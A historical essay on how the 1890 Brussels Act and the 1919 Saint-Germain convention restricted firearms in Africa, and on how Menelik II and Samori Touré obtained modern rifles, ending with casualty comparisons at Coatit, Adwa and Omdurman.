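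Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, argues that the ban served the joint interests of the empires then dividing up the continent. He traces its origin to East Africa, where a naval blockade in 1888–89 gave the German government reason to draft an international control scheme, much of which the conference later adopted. Germany was balancing its traders' interests against its security, and according to Miers its main concern was to keep arms from the rebels in its East African protectorate.

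Miers thinks Salisbury probably believed that restricting arms would leave Africans defenceless against slave raiders and concession hunters, which is nearly the opposite of the Act's argument. He still decided to limit the trade in precision arms, to stop the Arabs of East Africa from arming against Europeans.

The timing also fits the imperial account. As European armies took up magazine rifles, good single-shot rifles came onto the market cheaply and more of them reached Africa. In 1905 Greener paid only a little more for each of Australia's Martini-Henrys than Liège makers had charged for a shoddy remodelled gun in 1890. If army breech-loaders were going to be that cheap, price would no longer keep them out of African hands, and governments would need a rule to do so.

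*Zoning Control*, a 2022 legal history of the Brussels Act, argues that the Berlin conference of 1884–85 divided Africa politically and that the Act supplied the legal justification, because it created zones in which European states gave themselves powers that helped them to colonise and sometimes required them to. The Act's first article supports this reading. It lists the best means of fighting the slave trade and puts restricting firearms seventh, after colonial administration, occupied stations, roads and railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops.

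Many officials would have seen no conflict between the two aims, since they thought occupying the interior was the way to end the slave trade. The imperial account still explains more of the arms articles, including why governments exempted their own forces without limit and why traders could not sell rifles even where there was no slave trade. Private letters also support it, while the humanitarian account relies more on the powers' public statements.

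### Did governments keep machine guns back?

The Act's arms articles do not mention machine guns, so the Act is weaker evidence than it may appear for the claim, often made in popular accounts, that Europeans kept the machine gun to themselves. The "magazine guns" in the English versions translate the French *fusils à magasin*, which means repeating rifles, but English readers can easily mistake them for machine guns.

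The ban covered machine guns in practice, because a Maxim was a rifled breech-loader and officials in the zone could not release such weapons for sale. It also covered the Snider of 1866, so the Act is not evidence that governments singled out machine guns.

A government's refusal of a particular order would be better evidence, but a clear example involving machine guns is hard to find. British officials and members of Parliament who complained about leaks between 1891 and 1914 referred to rifles, or to arms in general.

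Evidence that dealers were willing to sell machine guns to African rulers is thin too. The best candidate for such a sale is Dahomey, a kingdom in what is now Benin, which signed an uneasy settlement with France in October 1890. Afterwards, according to a history of the war published by EBSCO, Dahomey bought modern weapons from German merchants. A New Zealand newspaper of April 1892, preserved in the archive Papers Past, reported that Dahomey's 12,000 or so troops were well armed and had machine guns. But the newspaper gave no source, and it treated Cotonou and Porto Novo, two separate towns, as one place.

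The evidence for the German sales is stronger than for the machine guns, and the sales show how little the treaty restrained merchants at first. Dahomey lay well inside the treaty's zone, and Germany had drafted the scheme, but the Act did not take effect until 2 April 1892. Dahomey had eighteen months to buy arms before then.

A ruler who found a willing seller would still have faced other problems. Ten minutes of continuous fire from a Maxim would use 6,000 cartridges, the same number that sixty of Japan's Satsuma rebels had between them for their whole campaign. The ruler would also need money to replace the cartridges, a crew who could clear a jam, and somebody to repair the gun. The Act banned cartridges as well as guns, so it would have hampered a ruler who already owned a machine gun almost as much as one trying to buy one.

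The documents support the claim that European governments agreed to withhold all breech-loaders, including machine guns, from ordinary sale in most of Africa. It is much less certain whether African rulers would otherwise have bought many machine guns. Some makers were willing to sell their newest rifles to states that European governments recognised.

### How arms got through

The Act controlled guns when they reached Africa. It did not require European governments to license exports, so a manufacturer in Liège broke no rule by shipping rifles to a port outside the zone.

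Muscat, in south-eastern Arabia, was such a port. Hansard (1908), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports that arms made up more than a quarter of Muscat's imports in 1907, and that about half of them came from Belgium, which had hosted the conference. Many British politicians worried about these rifles because they helped sustain fighting on India's north-west frontier, where New Zealand's old guns also turned up.

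The powers met in Brussels again in 1908 to make the arms articles stricter. France would not give up its right to unrestricted trade under an 1844 treaty with Muscat, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1911). By September 1909 the conference still had no result, and the government admitted that the Gulf traffic was still extensive (Hansard, 1909).

Guns also reached territory that the signatories governed. In March 1895 a member of Parliament asked whether 1,500 rifles had been imported into Brass, in Britain's Niger Coast Protectorate. Sir Edward Grey, then a junior foreign minister, did not confirm the number, but according to Hansard he said that such imports broke the Act and that an inquiry would look into how the people there had got "a large quantity of arms of precision". In 1908 another member raised alleged violations in the Congo State. Grey, by then foreign secretary, replied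 only that the conference would presumably be able to consider them, according to Hansard (1908).

The largest known leak of arms under the treaty was legal. Under Article X, a power that held the coast could not normally refuse passage to arms bound for another member's inland territory if that member declared they were for its own authorities and not for sale. In November 1890 Salisbury accepted that Ethiopia, which had joined the Act, could receive arms on these terms. In 1895 Italy, which claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia, appealed to the signatories through its ambassador Fava to stop the supply.

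Most of these arms came through Jibuti, the French port on the Gulf of Aden. In October 1891 the Government of India complained to London that the trade had existed since 1889 and had recently grown a great deal. In the letter, which is in Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*, it warned first that the guns might threaten Britain's Somali protectorate, and then mentioned the slave trade. It added that France took all the profit while Britain would probably bear the consequences, but conceded that Britain might be unable to act at once.

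The French authorities denied that the rules were failing. According to a Foreign Office letter of October 1905 (copy in the Qatar Digital Library), the French governor reported that a strict watch had found no smuggling at Jibuti. His report proves little, because arms passing through for the Ethiopian government were not contraband and he was judging his own officials.

In December 1906 Britain, France and Italy signed an agreement on the arms traffic. Its terms, in Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 3 'Arms traffic'*, included a joint approach to the Ethiopian emperor and closer supervision of the small sailing ships that carried arms from ports such as Jibuti and Aden. Around 1910 the authorities in British Somaliland made a concession on arms that local people took as permission to get as many rifles as they liked. When the governor of Jibuti asked whether these people could buy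 arms there, the British commissioner asked him to allow no sales, according to a letter in the same file.

In April 1912 France stopped arms bound for Ethiopia, using a clause in Article X that let a coastal power suspend transit if unrest inland threatened its safety. The clause had been available for about twenty years. Hansard (1913) records that a British minister told Parliament a year later that arms imported for the Ethiopian government had reached British Somaliland, British East Africa and the Sudan. In 1914, according to Hansard, France was still considering new rules for the trade.

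The Act's effect on rifle sales is harder to measure, because nobody could count the sales it prevented, while officials looked for the rifles that got through and recorded them. The controls probably reduced sales most where one power held both the coast and the land behind it, as Germany did in East Africa, and least where a recognised inland state could buy through another country's port.

### What the 1919 convention kept

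By 1919 the war had left huge stocks of weapons around the world, and the victors and their allies worried about where they would end up. On 10 September they signed a new convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris. The preamble, in H.M. Stationery Office's *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1919), states that the Brussels Act was no longer adequate. The new treaty replaced it among the parties.

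Much of the 1890 system survived. Importers still had to put guns in a public warehouse, officials registered and stamped each one, and a state bringing arms across a neighbour's territory had to guarantee that it would not sell them. The prohibited zone grew to cover all of Africa except Algeria, Libya and South Africa. It also took in Persia, the Arabian peninsula and the former Ottoman lands in Asia, which closed the gap at Muscat, at least on paper.

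The negotiators added export controls, which the Brussels Act had lacked, and this time they named machine guns. Governments promised to export weapons of war only to one another and under licence, and each had to publish a yearly report of the licences it granted. Inside the prohibited areas, nobody could make guns outside a government arsenal or repair them without a licence, which would have outlawed work like that of the Chokwe craftsman who copied a French flintlock in the 1850s.

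The convention ended the exception for flintlocks, leaving no cheap, inferior gun that anyone could legally buy. Africans could have firearms only for approved local defence or for personal use that officials accepted as legitimate. Access to guns now depended less on their quality than on whether the buyer was a government that other governments recognised.

Some governments objected to being placed in the restricted zone. Persia had signed the Brussels Act in 1890 as one of the powers restricting arms to Africa, but the 1919 convention placed it in the restricted zone even though it had not signed. *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'*, held by the Qatar Digital Library, shows that in June 1925 delegates to the League of Nations conference in Geneva to revise the convention were still arguing over Persia's case and voting on whether to make the Persian Gulf a special zone.

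## How Menelik and Samori closed much of the gap

The Brussels Act let traders sell Africans flintlocks and nothing better. Menelik II of Ethiopia and Samori Touré both ruled inside the treaty's zone but equipped their armies with breech-loaders anyway. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, Menelik had more than five times as many rifles as the Italians he faced, and most of his were nearly as good as theirs. Samori rearmed in about a year, but the French troops facing him switched to a new rifle at almost the same time, and his best supply route closed soon afterwards.

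### Ethiopia's guns in 1887

In the 1880s Ethiopia was an empire of provinces whose lords raised their own troops. The emperor, Yohannes IV, came from Tigray in the north, and his strongest vassal was Menelik, king of Shoa in the centre. In 1887 the Italian Cecchi estimated how many men each province could raise and what weapons they had. *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896*, a popular military history by McLachlan, prints his figures. The last column below is the share of firearms that were breech-loaders.

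| Province | Men | With firearms | With breech-loaders | Share of firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amhara | 35,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Tigray | 20,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 53% |
| Gojjam | 20,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 18% |
| Shoa | 70,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 | 32% |
| Total | 145,000 | 71,000 | 28,000 | 39% |

By Cecchi's figures, about half of Ethiopia's soldiers had a gun, and six in ten of those guns were muzzle-loaders, including some flintlocks. His numbers are round and he was an outsider, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals.

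The north was better armed than Menelik's own kingdom, mainly because it had captured rifles from Egypt. Egyptian armies invaded in 1875 and 1876 with Remingtons that Ismail had bought, and Yohannes destroyed both armies. Dunn puts the number of rifles he captured at almost 20,000. Cecchi estimated that Amhara and Tigray together had 18,000 breech-loaders, so most of these may have been captured Remingtons.

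Shoa had a longer history of buying guns. According to United Nations University's *Firearms in rural and traditional ethiopia and human rights*, Shoa's kings got them through Zeyla, a port on the Gulf of Aden, and in 1839 King Sahle Sellassie watched 6,000 men with muskets parade. Menelik inherited the trade and a large stock of muskets, which were no longer of much military use.

Caulk (1972) argues in *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* that firearms did not help Tewodros, emperor from 1855 to 1868, win the throne. By the last quarter of the century, nobody could contend for it without breech-loaders. Menelik's overlord had 20,000 modern rifles, so Menelik had a reason to buy his own before Italy threatened him.

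### How Menelik got his rifles

Two observers of the Adwa campaign, an Italian lieutenant named Melli and a Russian traveller named Elez, listed the Ethiopian army's rifles by commander. Menelik had 25,000 and the empress, Taytu, had 3,000. Menelik's cousin Ras Mekonnen (*ras* was a title of high rank), the governor of Harar, had 15,000. Five other contingents brought the total to 80,000. Another 20,000 or so men had only spears and swords. McLachlan thinks Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loaders, but adds that not even the commanders knew the exact size of their forces.

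If 80,000 is right, Ethiopia had only slightly more guns at Adwa than Cecchi had credited it with nine years earlier. The big change was in the kind of gun. Most of the 80,000 were single-shot breech-loaders, though some muzzle-loaders probably remained. In January 1895, between a third and a half of the guns in Ras Mangasha's army from Tigray were still muzzle-loaders, about the same share as in Tigray in 1887. The new rifles seem to have gone mostly to Menelik's own followers and to Harar.

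Even if all 80,000 guns were breech-loaders, Ethiopia had added 52,000 since 1887, fewer than 6,000 a year. One Dutch firm on the Congo was importing 24,000 converted muskets a year in the 1880s. Europe had plenty of guns to sell, but Menelik struggled to get the right ones past the governments that controlled the coast.

#### Italy

Of the suppliers whose figures are known, Italy sent Menelik the most rifles. In 1881 its envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, agreed to send him 5,000 Remingtons. According to Dunn, the Nagant brothers of Liège had made them for the Pope's army, and Italy acquired them when it captured Rome in 1870. Their 12.7 mm cartridge did not suit the Italian army, so Italy lost little by giving them up. Italian officials hoped that a stronger Menelik would weaken Yohannes and make it easier to take Ethiopian land.

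On 8 February 1896, three weeks before Adwa, Italian officials added up the arms their country had helped Menelik obtain. Their list, which Caulk found in the Italian colonial archives, included more than 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remingtons, and 5,800 Vetterlis, the rifle that Italy's own infantry carried. It also included millions of cartridges and a few machine guns and field guns. The officials worked from very incomplete records, so the real totals could be higher.

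About two in five of the guns Italy sent Menelik were muzzle-loaders, much like those Rimbaud took inland. But Italy also sent nearly 20,000 breech-loaders. It gave him a few machine guns too, when it wanted him as an ally, which counts against the popular idea that Europeans kept such weapons to themselves.

In January 1887 Ethiopian troops destroyed an Italian column of about 500 men at Dogali, near the Red Sea coast, and by the end of the year Italy was enforcing an arms embargo against Ethiopia. In practice the embargo restricted Emperor Yohannes, while Italy supplied guns to Menelik, his most dangerous vassal, in return for neutrality in the conflict. McLachlan dates most sales of the Pope's old Remingtons to 1883 to 1888, and a photograph from 1890 shows a chief's attendant with a Vetterli of the improved 1887 pattern.

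Yohannes died in battle against the Sudanese in March 1889, and Menelik proclaimed himself emperor. In May he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Italian text of Article 17 gave Italy control of Ethiopia's foreign affairs, while the Amharic text only let him use Italy as a go-between if he wished. Menelik renounced the treaty in February 1893, and Italian supplies dried up as relations collapsed. An Ethiopian poem of the period mocked the people who had sold Menelik his Vetterlis: "How, having made the instrument of death, can he give it away?"

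#### France, Russia and the dealers

After the break with Italy, Menelik could still import government arms through Jibuti because Ethiopia was a party to the Brussels Act. Italy protested in 1895, relying on its claim to a protectorate under the disputed Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale. France, which held the port, did not want to accept that claim because Italian control of Ethiopia might one day threaten French colonies in central Africa.

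The size of the French trade is uncertain. Caulk calls it obscure but considerable, and the published totals don't clarify it. Çakar (2020), in *Habeşistan İmparatoru II. Menelik'in Silah Taciri*, a study of Menelik's arms dealer, puts Yohannes's purchases of French Gras rifles at 24 million Maria Theresa thalers. That figure can't be right, because even at ten thalers a rifle it would have bought 2.4 million rifles, thirty times the number at Adwa.

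Russian supplies are just as hard to count. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* names Russia and France as Ethiopia's main backers in the 1880s and 1890s, and attributes Russia's help to sympathy for a fellow Orthodox Christian country. Russia sent Berdans, single-shot breech-loaders of American design. McLachlan says there were a fair number, but neither source gives a figure. Menelik also owned German 1888-pattern magazine rifles. Forgotten Weapons' *Rifles of Emperor Menelik II* shows two with his mark, but they are not evidence that his troops had such rifles at Adwa, because the date he bought them is unknown.

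Private dealers did much to close the gap. Sarkis Terzian, an Armenian born in the Ottoman Empire in 1868, came to Harar in 1882 to work for his uncle. He entered Menelik's service after Menelik took the town in 1887, and later became governor of two districts. In 1892 he took 1,600 kilograms of ivory and 300 kilograms of civet fur to Europe and sold them in Paris and London. He had to spend part of the proceeds on weapons, and that year he bought 80,000 francs' worth of Gras rifles in Belgium, five times the sum Rimbaud had carried away from his caravan. At ten to twenty francs a rifle, which is only a guess, he would have bought between 4,000 and 8,000.

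The Ottoman government noticed Terzian's trips because it suspected any Armenian who bought guns of supplying revolutionaries in Anatolia. In September 1893 its embassy in Brussels reported that he had bought a large number of rifles from factories in Liège and moved some of them to Marseille. From there the rifles went by sea to Jibuti and then inland. The report is useful evidence because the diplomats were looking for guns going to Anatolia and had nothing to gain from exaggerating Menelik's strength.

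Çakar argues that colonial powers liked to use private dealers, who could carry out a government's policy without exposing that government to diplomatic protest. Terzian was especially convenient because, as an official of an inland state that had joined the Act, he could plausibly present his purchases as government arms.

| Source | Breech-loaders | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Captured from Egypt, 1875–76 | Almost 20,000 Remingtons | Fairly firm, but Yohannes's army took them and many had 20 years' wear by 1896 |
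| Italy | About 14,000 Remingtons and 5,800 Vetterlis | An official estimate from incomplete records |
| Terzian's 1892 purchase | Gras rifles worth 80,000 francs | Value known, number not |
| Other French sales | "Considerable", mostly Gras | No reliable total |
| Russia | Berdans | No total |
| Egyptian stores at Harar, 1887 | Some | No total |

The first two rows total about 40,000 rifles, half the number at Adwa. If the other half included few muzzle-loaders, most of it must have come from France, Russia and the dealers. Menelik could therefore lose Italy, his largest known supplier, three years before the war and still bring a modern army to Adwa.

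### What the Italian army carried

General Baratieri led 14,519 riflemen to Adwa, about 6,600 of them African troops. Ras Mekonnen alone had more rifles than Baratieri's whole force. Most of the Italian force seems to have carried the 1887 Vetterli, which had a four-round magazine. Italy already had a better rifle, the 1891 Carcano, which held six rounds and fired a small smokeless cartridge. The Carcano would have given the Italians a full generation's advantage over an army with Remingtons and Gras rifles.

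Historians disagree about whether any of Baratieri's men had the Carcano. McLachlan says the rifle had arrived in Eritrea, the Italian colony on the Red Sea, but later in the same book he writes that no troops there were issued with it until the summer of 1896. Both statements could be true if the rifles were in storage. Probably few of the soldiers at Adwa, if any, had Carcanos.

Italy was short of the new smokeless cartridges, and its nearly bankrupt government did not want to order more. The army therefore took Carcanos back from some of the men it was sending to Africa and gave them older rifles, for which it had more cartridges in store. Britain had made a similar choice ten years earlier when it shelved the Enfield-Martini.

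Some of the Italian reinforcements received Remingtons instead of Vetterlis. These rifles, a few of which dated from the Pope's army, came from the same stock from which Italy had been supplying Menelik since 1881. Some had been badly stored and were unreliable. They were also slow to reload, especially for men trained on a bolt-action rifle with a magazine. To reload a Vetterli, a soldier worked the bolt, which threw out the empty case and pushed in the next round. With a Remington he had to cock the hammer, roll the breechblock back with his thumb, pull out the empty case with his fingers, put in a new cartridge and close the breech.

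The rifles used at Adwa differed less than the two countries' best weapons did. Italian soldiers with Vetterlis had a four-round magazine that most Ethiopians lacked, but fired a similarly large bullet. Those with Remingtons carried the most common rifle in the Ethiopian army and had less practice with it than the Ethiopians. Several thousand Ethiopians also had Vetterlis, and a few had Lebels, which were a generation ahead of what most Italians carried. A portrait painted a few months after the battle shows Menelik holding a Lebel.

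The artillery was also fairly even. Italy had 56 guns, mostly light mountain guns with brass barrels and a range of about 4,200 yards. Ethiopia had 42, some taken from the Egyptians, and an observer described them as "of all calibres and systems". Shells were scarce and the crews got little practice. Menelik also had several quick-firing guns, perhaps six of them 37 mm Hotchkiss cannon, whose later models had a longer range than the Italian guns. According to *From Yohannes to Menilek*, an article on innovation in Ethiopian history, a French officer named Carrère trained the Hotchkiss crews before the battle.

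It is unclear whether Italy used machine guns at Adwa. A photograph shows a Gardner gun in Eritrea, and two Italian batteries had "quick-firers", but that term could mean ordinary cannon or automatic weapons. If they were automatic, they did not open fire until the Italian army was beaten.

### Cartridges and workshops in Ethiopia

Buying from so many sources left Menelik's army with at least a dozen kinds of rifle, including Sniders, Martini-Henrys, Chassepots, Gras rifles, Berdans, Mausers, Winchesters, Vetterlis and Remingtons. Few of them could share ammunition. The Snider took a 14.6 mm cartridge, the Gras an 11 mm one, and the Chassepot a paper cartridge that none of the others could use. Even the Remingtons differed, since the Egyptian rifles took an 11 mm round and the Pope's a 12.7 mm one.

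Menelik set up a quartermaster service, and some lords supplied men who ran short, but soldiers generally had to find their own cartridges. They had good reason to hoard them, because cartridges also served as money. As late as 1903, Dunn writes, sixteen empty Remington cases were worth one thaler, and the mint at Harar had made coins from the bases of cases. The cartridges soldiers took into battle were therefore often old, and some had been reloaded with poor local powder and bullets carved from slate.

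Menelik's army still seems to have been well supplied at Adwa. If the "some millions" of cartridges from Italy were two or three million, there were 100 to 150 for each breech-loader Italy had sent, at least as many as the Satsuma rebels had per man. Menelik also kept buying from other suppliers. Ethiopian soldiers saved ammunition by getting close before they fired. The British traveller Augustus Wylde judged them accurate at up to 400 to 600 yards and said they never wasted a cartridge if they could help it.

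Ethiopian rulers had long wanted to make weapons as well as buy them. Tewodros forced European missionaries to cast cannon at Gafat, in the north-west, and to teach Ethiopians how. Menelik made a smaller request of Alfred Ilg, a young Swiss engineer who came to work for him in 1878. The king reportedly asked Ilg first for a pair of shoes and then for a rifle. Ilg objected that he did not know how to make one, and that it would cost far more than an imported rifle and be much worse. Menelik replied that the cost did not matter, because he wanted to know whether a rifle could be made in the country. Ilg made it, and Menelik put it in a place of honour in his armoury.

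According to Caulk, Menelik's government opened a cartridge factory and built a new powder mill, but no rifle factory. This made sense for a ruler who could import rifles, since a rifle lasts for years and a cartridge is used up in one shot. Village smiths repaired the rifles. Wylde, who visited Adwa in 1883, thought their work "of the roughest description", but the Remingtons kept firing.

Provincial lords built up their own stocks of rifles and gave them to their best men, so Menelik and Taytu controlled only about a third of the 80,000 rifles at Adwa. Caulk concludes that the spread of modern rifles helped keep power in Ethiopia divided. The country also had more buyers as a result. Mekonnen, who controlled Harar and its trade routes, was himself an important importer.

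### Samori's muskets and repeaters

Samori Touré built his empire around the upper Niger, in what is now Guinea and Mali. His regular soldiers, the *sofa*, were infantry with firearms, and he could also call on a conscripted reserve, contingents from subject chiefs and some cavalry. Legassick's *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898* (1966) reconstructs Samori's army mainly from the memoirs of French officers who fought or visited him.

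Until 1891 Samori's army relied on muskets from the coast, most of them from Freetown in British Sierra Leone. Louis-Gustave Binger, a French officer who visited Samori in 1887, described eighteen men whom Samori called his *tirailleurs*, the French word for African riflemen in French service. Only eight had even a Gras or a Chassepot. Yves Person, a historian who worked in the French archives, warned Legassick that Binger was sometimes unreliable, but the count fits other sources on the army at that date. Menelik's Shoa had about 8,000 breech-loaders in 1887.

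Samori had signed a treaty with the French and supposed that it entitled him to modern weapons, but they had no intention of supplying any. Instead, they gave repeating rifles to his enemy Tiéba, the ruler of Sikasso. Samori also courted the British. He sent an envoy to Freetown in 1885, received several British missions and halted his armies near Sierra Leone when Britain asked him to.

Samori negotiated directly with traders in British-ruled Freetown, and between mid-1891 and mid-1892 his troops exchanged their muskets for breech-loaders and repeaters. They got Winchesters, Mausers, Gras rifles and Chassepots. French writers disagreed about how many of these were repeaters.

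Étienne Péroz, a French officer who had met Samori in the 1880s, wrote that the guns of Samori's soldiers had no chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces. In the campaign of 1891–92, Péroz came under accurate fire from 700 yards. Person considered Péroz even less reliable than Binger, but this account contradicted Péroz's own earlier opinion, and other French officers also praised Samori's army. Part of the improvement came from men who had learned to shoot in French service and then joined Samori.

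Samori's rifles were expensive. In the region a musket cost 12,000 to 25,000 cowries, the shells that served as money, and a horse cost 200,000 to 400,000, about as much as sixteen muskets. Ethiopia bred its own horses, and Cecchi credited it with 57,000 mounted men, but Samori had to buy his horses from the north and later from the Mossi states in what is now Burkina Faso. According to a French history that Legassick cites, buyers paid for repeating rifles with captives. Such sales fit the Brussels Act's claim that firearms and the slave trade reinforced each other, although Samori's French opponents were not selling him rifles.

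### What Samori's smiths could make

Samori set smiths to copying European rifles, which Menelik had tried only once. Legassick dates the start of this industry to the rearmament of 1891–92 or earlier. Two accounts describe the copies as Gras rifles and two as Kropatscheks, which were Gras rifles with a tube magazine under the barrel. A visitor could easily mistake one for the other, and the smiths may have made both.

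A Kropatschek would have been much harder to copy than a Gras. To copy a Gras, a smith needed a rifled barrel, a bolt that closed tightly enough to hold the gas, a firing pin and an extractor. The Kropatschek also had a mechanism that lifted each cartridge from the magazine to the chamber, and a small error in any of its parts would have jammed it.

The smiths probably made few rifles compared with the number bought through the trade. Legassick credits the rearmament to the Freetown merchants and mentions the local industry separately, and filing a rifle by hand is slow. The copies would have mattered more after 1892, when rifles from the coast became hard to get.

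Cartridges were a harder problem. Most of Samori's came from Spandau, the Prussian arsenal town near Berlin. Some of his Mausers had been altered to fire the Gras cartridge, and some of his Chassepots to take a metal cartridge, probably also the Gras. These alterations reduced the kinds of ammunition he needed, which was a more orderly solution than Ethiopia's. While the French in West Africa still carried Gras and Kropatschek rifles, Samori's men could also fire any cartridges they captured.

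The French learned how much ammunition Samori had when they took his powder store at Tukoro. Legassick, following one of the officers present, lists 70,000 loaded cartridges, 80,000 empty cases, 300 kilograms of bullets and 50,000 kilograms of powder. The 70,000 cartridges would have lasted the Japanese army little more than five hours at the rate it used ammunition in the Satsuma rebellion.

The powder figure looks too high, since carrying 50,000 kilograms would have taken two thousand porters with 25 kilograms each. Even so, Samori was short of cartridge cases rather than powder. A Gras cartridge held only about five grams, so a tenth of that amount would have filled all the empty cases more than ten times over.

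People in the region knew how to make gunpowder. Legassick gives their recipe as seven parts saltpetre to two of charcoal and one of sulphur, close to European mixtures. They found the saltpetre and charcoal locally and imported the sulphur. Anyone with lead and a mould could cast bullets. The 300 kilograms of lead at Tukoro would have made about 12,000 bullets at 25 grams each.

The hardest parts of a cartridge to make were the brass case and the primer, the small cap of explosive in its base. The 80,000 empty cases suggest that Samori's men collected them for reloading because his smiths could not make enough new ones. Dunn reports that Sudanese reloaders who ran out of primers after 1898 used match heads instead. Samori's workshops could not make smokeless powder, because that required treating cellulose with acids rather than mixing saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur.

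### Why Menelik's supply lasted longer

| | Menelik | Samori |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes, customs duties and ivory | Captives and trade goods, part of which went on horses |
| Ports | Jibuti, in French hands but open to him | Freetown until about 1892, then smaller and more distant outlets |
| Suppliers | Italy, France, Russia, private dealers | Mainly Freetown merchants |
| Cartridges | Millions from Italy alone, and a cartridge factory | German imports, with reloading |
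| Opponent's rifle | Vetterli, some Remingtons | Lebel from 1892 |

Menelik had more money than Samori, but access to rifles was probably a more important difference. Menelik reorganised taxation, which brought in mostly food and labour, and collected customs duties on a growing foreign trade. Samori could still pay for thousands of kilometres of caravan traffic and rearm his troops within a year when traders were willing to sell. He ran short of rifles after 1892 because fewer could reach him.

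Each ruler's access to the sea depended on which European power he was fighting. Menelik was fighting Italy, and France, which controlled his best port, wanted Italy to fail. Samori was fighting France, and each French advance cut into the roads that brought his guns. Britain, his only other powerful neighbour, did not want to fight France for him. In 1892 the French seized repeating rifles on their way to him from Freetown.

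The Brussels Act made it even harder for Samori to buy modern rifles. After it took effect in April 1892, in the last months of his rearmament, officials in Freetown could not lawfully release breech-loaders for ordinary sale. Samori had not joined the Act, so he also lacked Menelik's right to bring arms through a neighbour's port. Geography had little to do with this legal difference, since both men ruled inland states and bought through ports that Europeans controlled.

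France and Italy also made different choices about their own rifles. French troops in the western Sudan, the French name for the upper Niger region, first used the Lebel against Samori in the 1892 campaign. Samori had just moved from muskets to breech-loaders and repeaters, which should have brought him level with the Kropatscheks that French columns had used since 1885. Within months, the Lebel put him a generation behind again. It also fired an 8 mm cartridge that did not fit any of his rifles, so captured French ammunition became much less useful to him.

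The gap Menelik faced at Adwa was small partly because he bought well and partly because Italy, to save money on cartridges, did not use its comparable rifle, the Carcano. If Baratieri's men had carried Carcanos and enough rounds, Menelik's 80,000 rifles would have been about as far behind as Samori's were.

Caulk cites studies of other West African states whose rearmament was "too little and too late", and "too late" describes Samori's case better than "too little". Menelik had been collecting breech-loaders since at least 1881, fifteen years before Adwa. Samori made his main purchases after France had begun its advance, in what was nearly his last year of easy access to Freetown.

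From 1893 Samori moved his base east and put much of his effort into finding new arms suppliers. Legassick traces arms that reached Samori from the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) along existing trade routes. Rifles also came from Monrovia in Liberia, and in 1894 a French officer died when he surprised a convoy carrying them. At Dabakala, in the north of what is now Ivory Coast, almost all of Samori's blacksmiths had recently come from Bonduku, a trading town further east. French troops captured Samori in 1898.

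## What the remaining gap was worth in battle

Three battles give a rough idea of what better weapons were worth. At Coatit, in January 1895, an army from Tigray with many old muzzle-loaders lost to an Italian-led force less than a third its size. Fourteen months later, Menelik's better-armed army beat the Italians at Adwa. At Omdurman, in Sudan, in September 1898, a British-led army with magazine rifles and machine guns killed about 12,000 men and lost about 48. Numbers, ground and leadership also differed, so weapons alone don't explain the results.

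| Battle | Colonial army | Opposing army | Colonial killed and wounded | Opposing killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatit | 3,883 | 12,000 with firearms, 7,000 with swords and spears | 324 | About 4,500 |
| Adwa | 14,519–19,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 7,100–7,600, plus 3,000–4,000 prisoners | 12,000–17,000 |
| Omdurman | About 25,800 | 35,000–50,000 | About 430 | About 25,000, plus 5,000 prisoners |

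### Coatit and Adwa

Ras Mangasha led the Tigrayans at Coatit against Baratieri, who had four mountain guns. Only 171 of Baratieri's men were Italian. The rest were local irregulars and ascari, African soldiers in Italian service. According to McLachlan, the guns surprised the Tigrayan camp at dawn, and the ascari then alternated steady volleys with bayonet charges. At one point Mangasha's men pushed the whole Italian line back, but onto stronger ground, where it broke every later attack. Mangasha withdrew the following night.

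The Italian side lost 95 killed and 229 wounded. McLachlan puts the Tigrayan loss at about 1,500 killed and twice as many wounded. Some accounts give 4,500 dead and 10,000 wounded, which would be three-quarters of the army. The 4,500 may be the total of dead and wounded, mistaken for the dead alone.

The estimates for Adwa vary more. McLachlan counts 6,133 dead on the Italian side, about 2,000 of them ascari. The London Review of Books' *The Battle of Adwa*, a review of the historian Raymond Jonas's book, gives 4,600 Italian and 1,000 ascari dead. Origins' *When Ethiopia Stunned World* cites a report of only about 3,600 dead but says nobody knows the exact number. For the Ethiopians, the review gives 4,000 to 6,000 killed and 8,000 wounded, and McLachlan gives about 7,000 killed and 10,000 wounded. In all three accounts, the Italian army lost a far larger share of its men.

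### Omdurman

The Mahdists, followers of a religious leader who had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s, fought at Omdurman under his successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi. General Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against them. Winston Churchill, who rode with the 21st Lancers as a young officer, estimates the Khalifa's army at about 50,000 men in *The River War*. The main body had 12,000 riflemen and 13,000 spearmen, and nearly all of another 13,000 carried swords and spears. Some of the rifles were probably Remingtons captured from Egypt in 1883.

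About 14,000 Mahdists made the first attack, across an open plain. Kitchener's artillery opened fire at some 3,000 yards, and his infantry and Maxims joined in later. More than 2,000 Mahdists were killed and perhaps as many wounded, while his side had about 150 casualties.

This attack provides something close to a controlled comparison, because the British infantry had magazine rifles while the Sudanese battalions further along the line had single-shot Martini-Henrys. The attack stopped about 800 yards from the British but came within 300 yards of the Sudanese, and one old man carrying a flag got within 150. The newer rifle therefore stopped the attack up to 500 yards farther away, although other weapons may have contributed. Churchill spent much of the attack behind the river bank with the horses, so he probably got the distances from others.

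But the Sudanese battalions also stopped the charge, and won in their part of the field, with Martini-Henrys, which were of the same generation as their opponents' Remingtons.

The Lancers lost the advantage of range when they charged a thin line of riflemen and discovered some 2,700 men in a dry watercourse behind it. The two sides fought hand to hand, mostly with swords and spears, and within two minutes 70 of the regiment's fewer than 400 men were killed or wounded. The regiment made up less than 2 percent of Kitchener's army but suffered about one in six of its casualties. The survivors then dismounted and opened fire with magazine carbines, and the Mahdists retreated.

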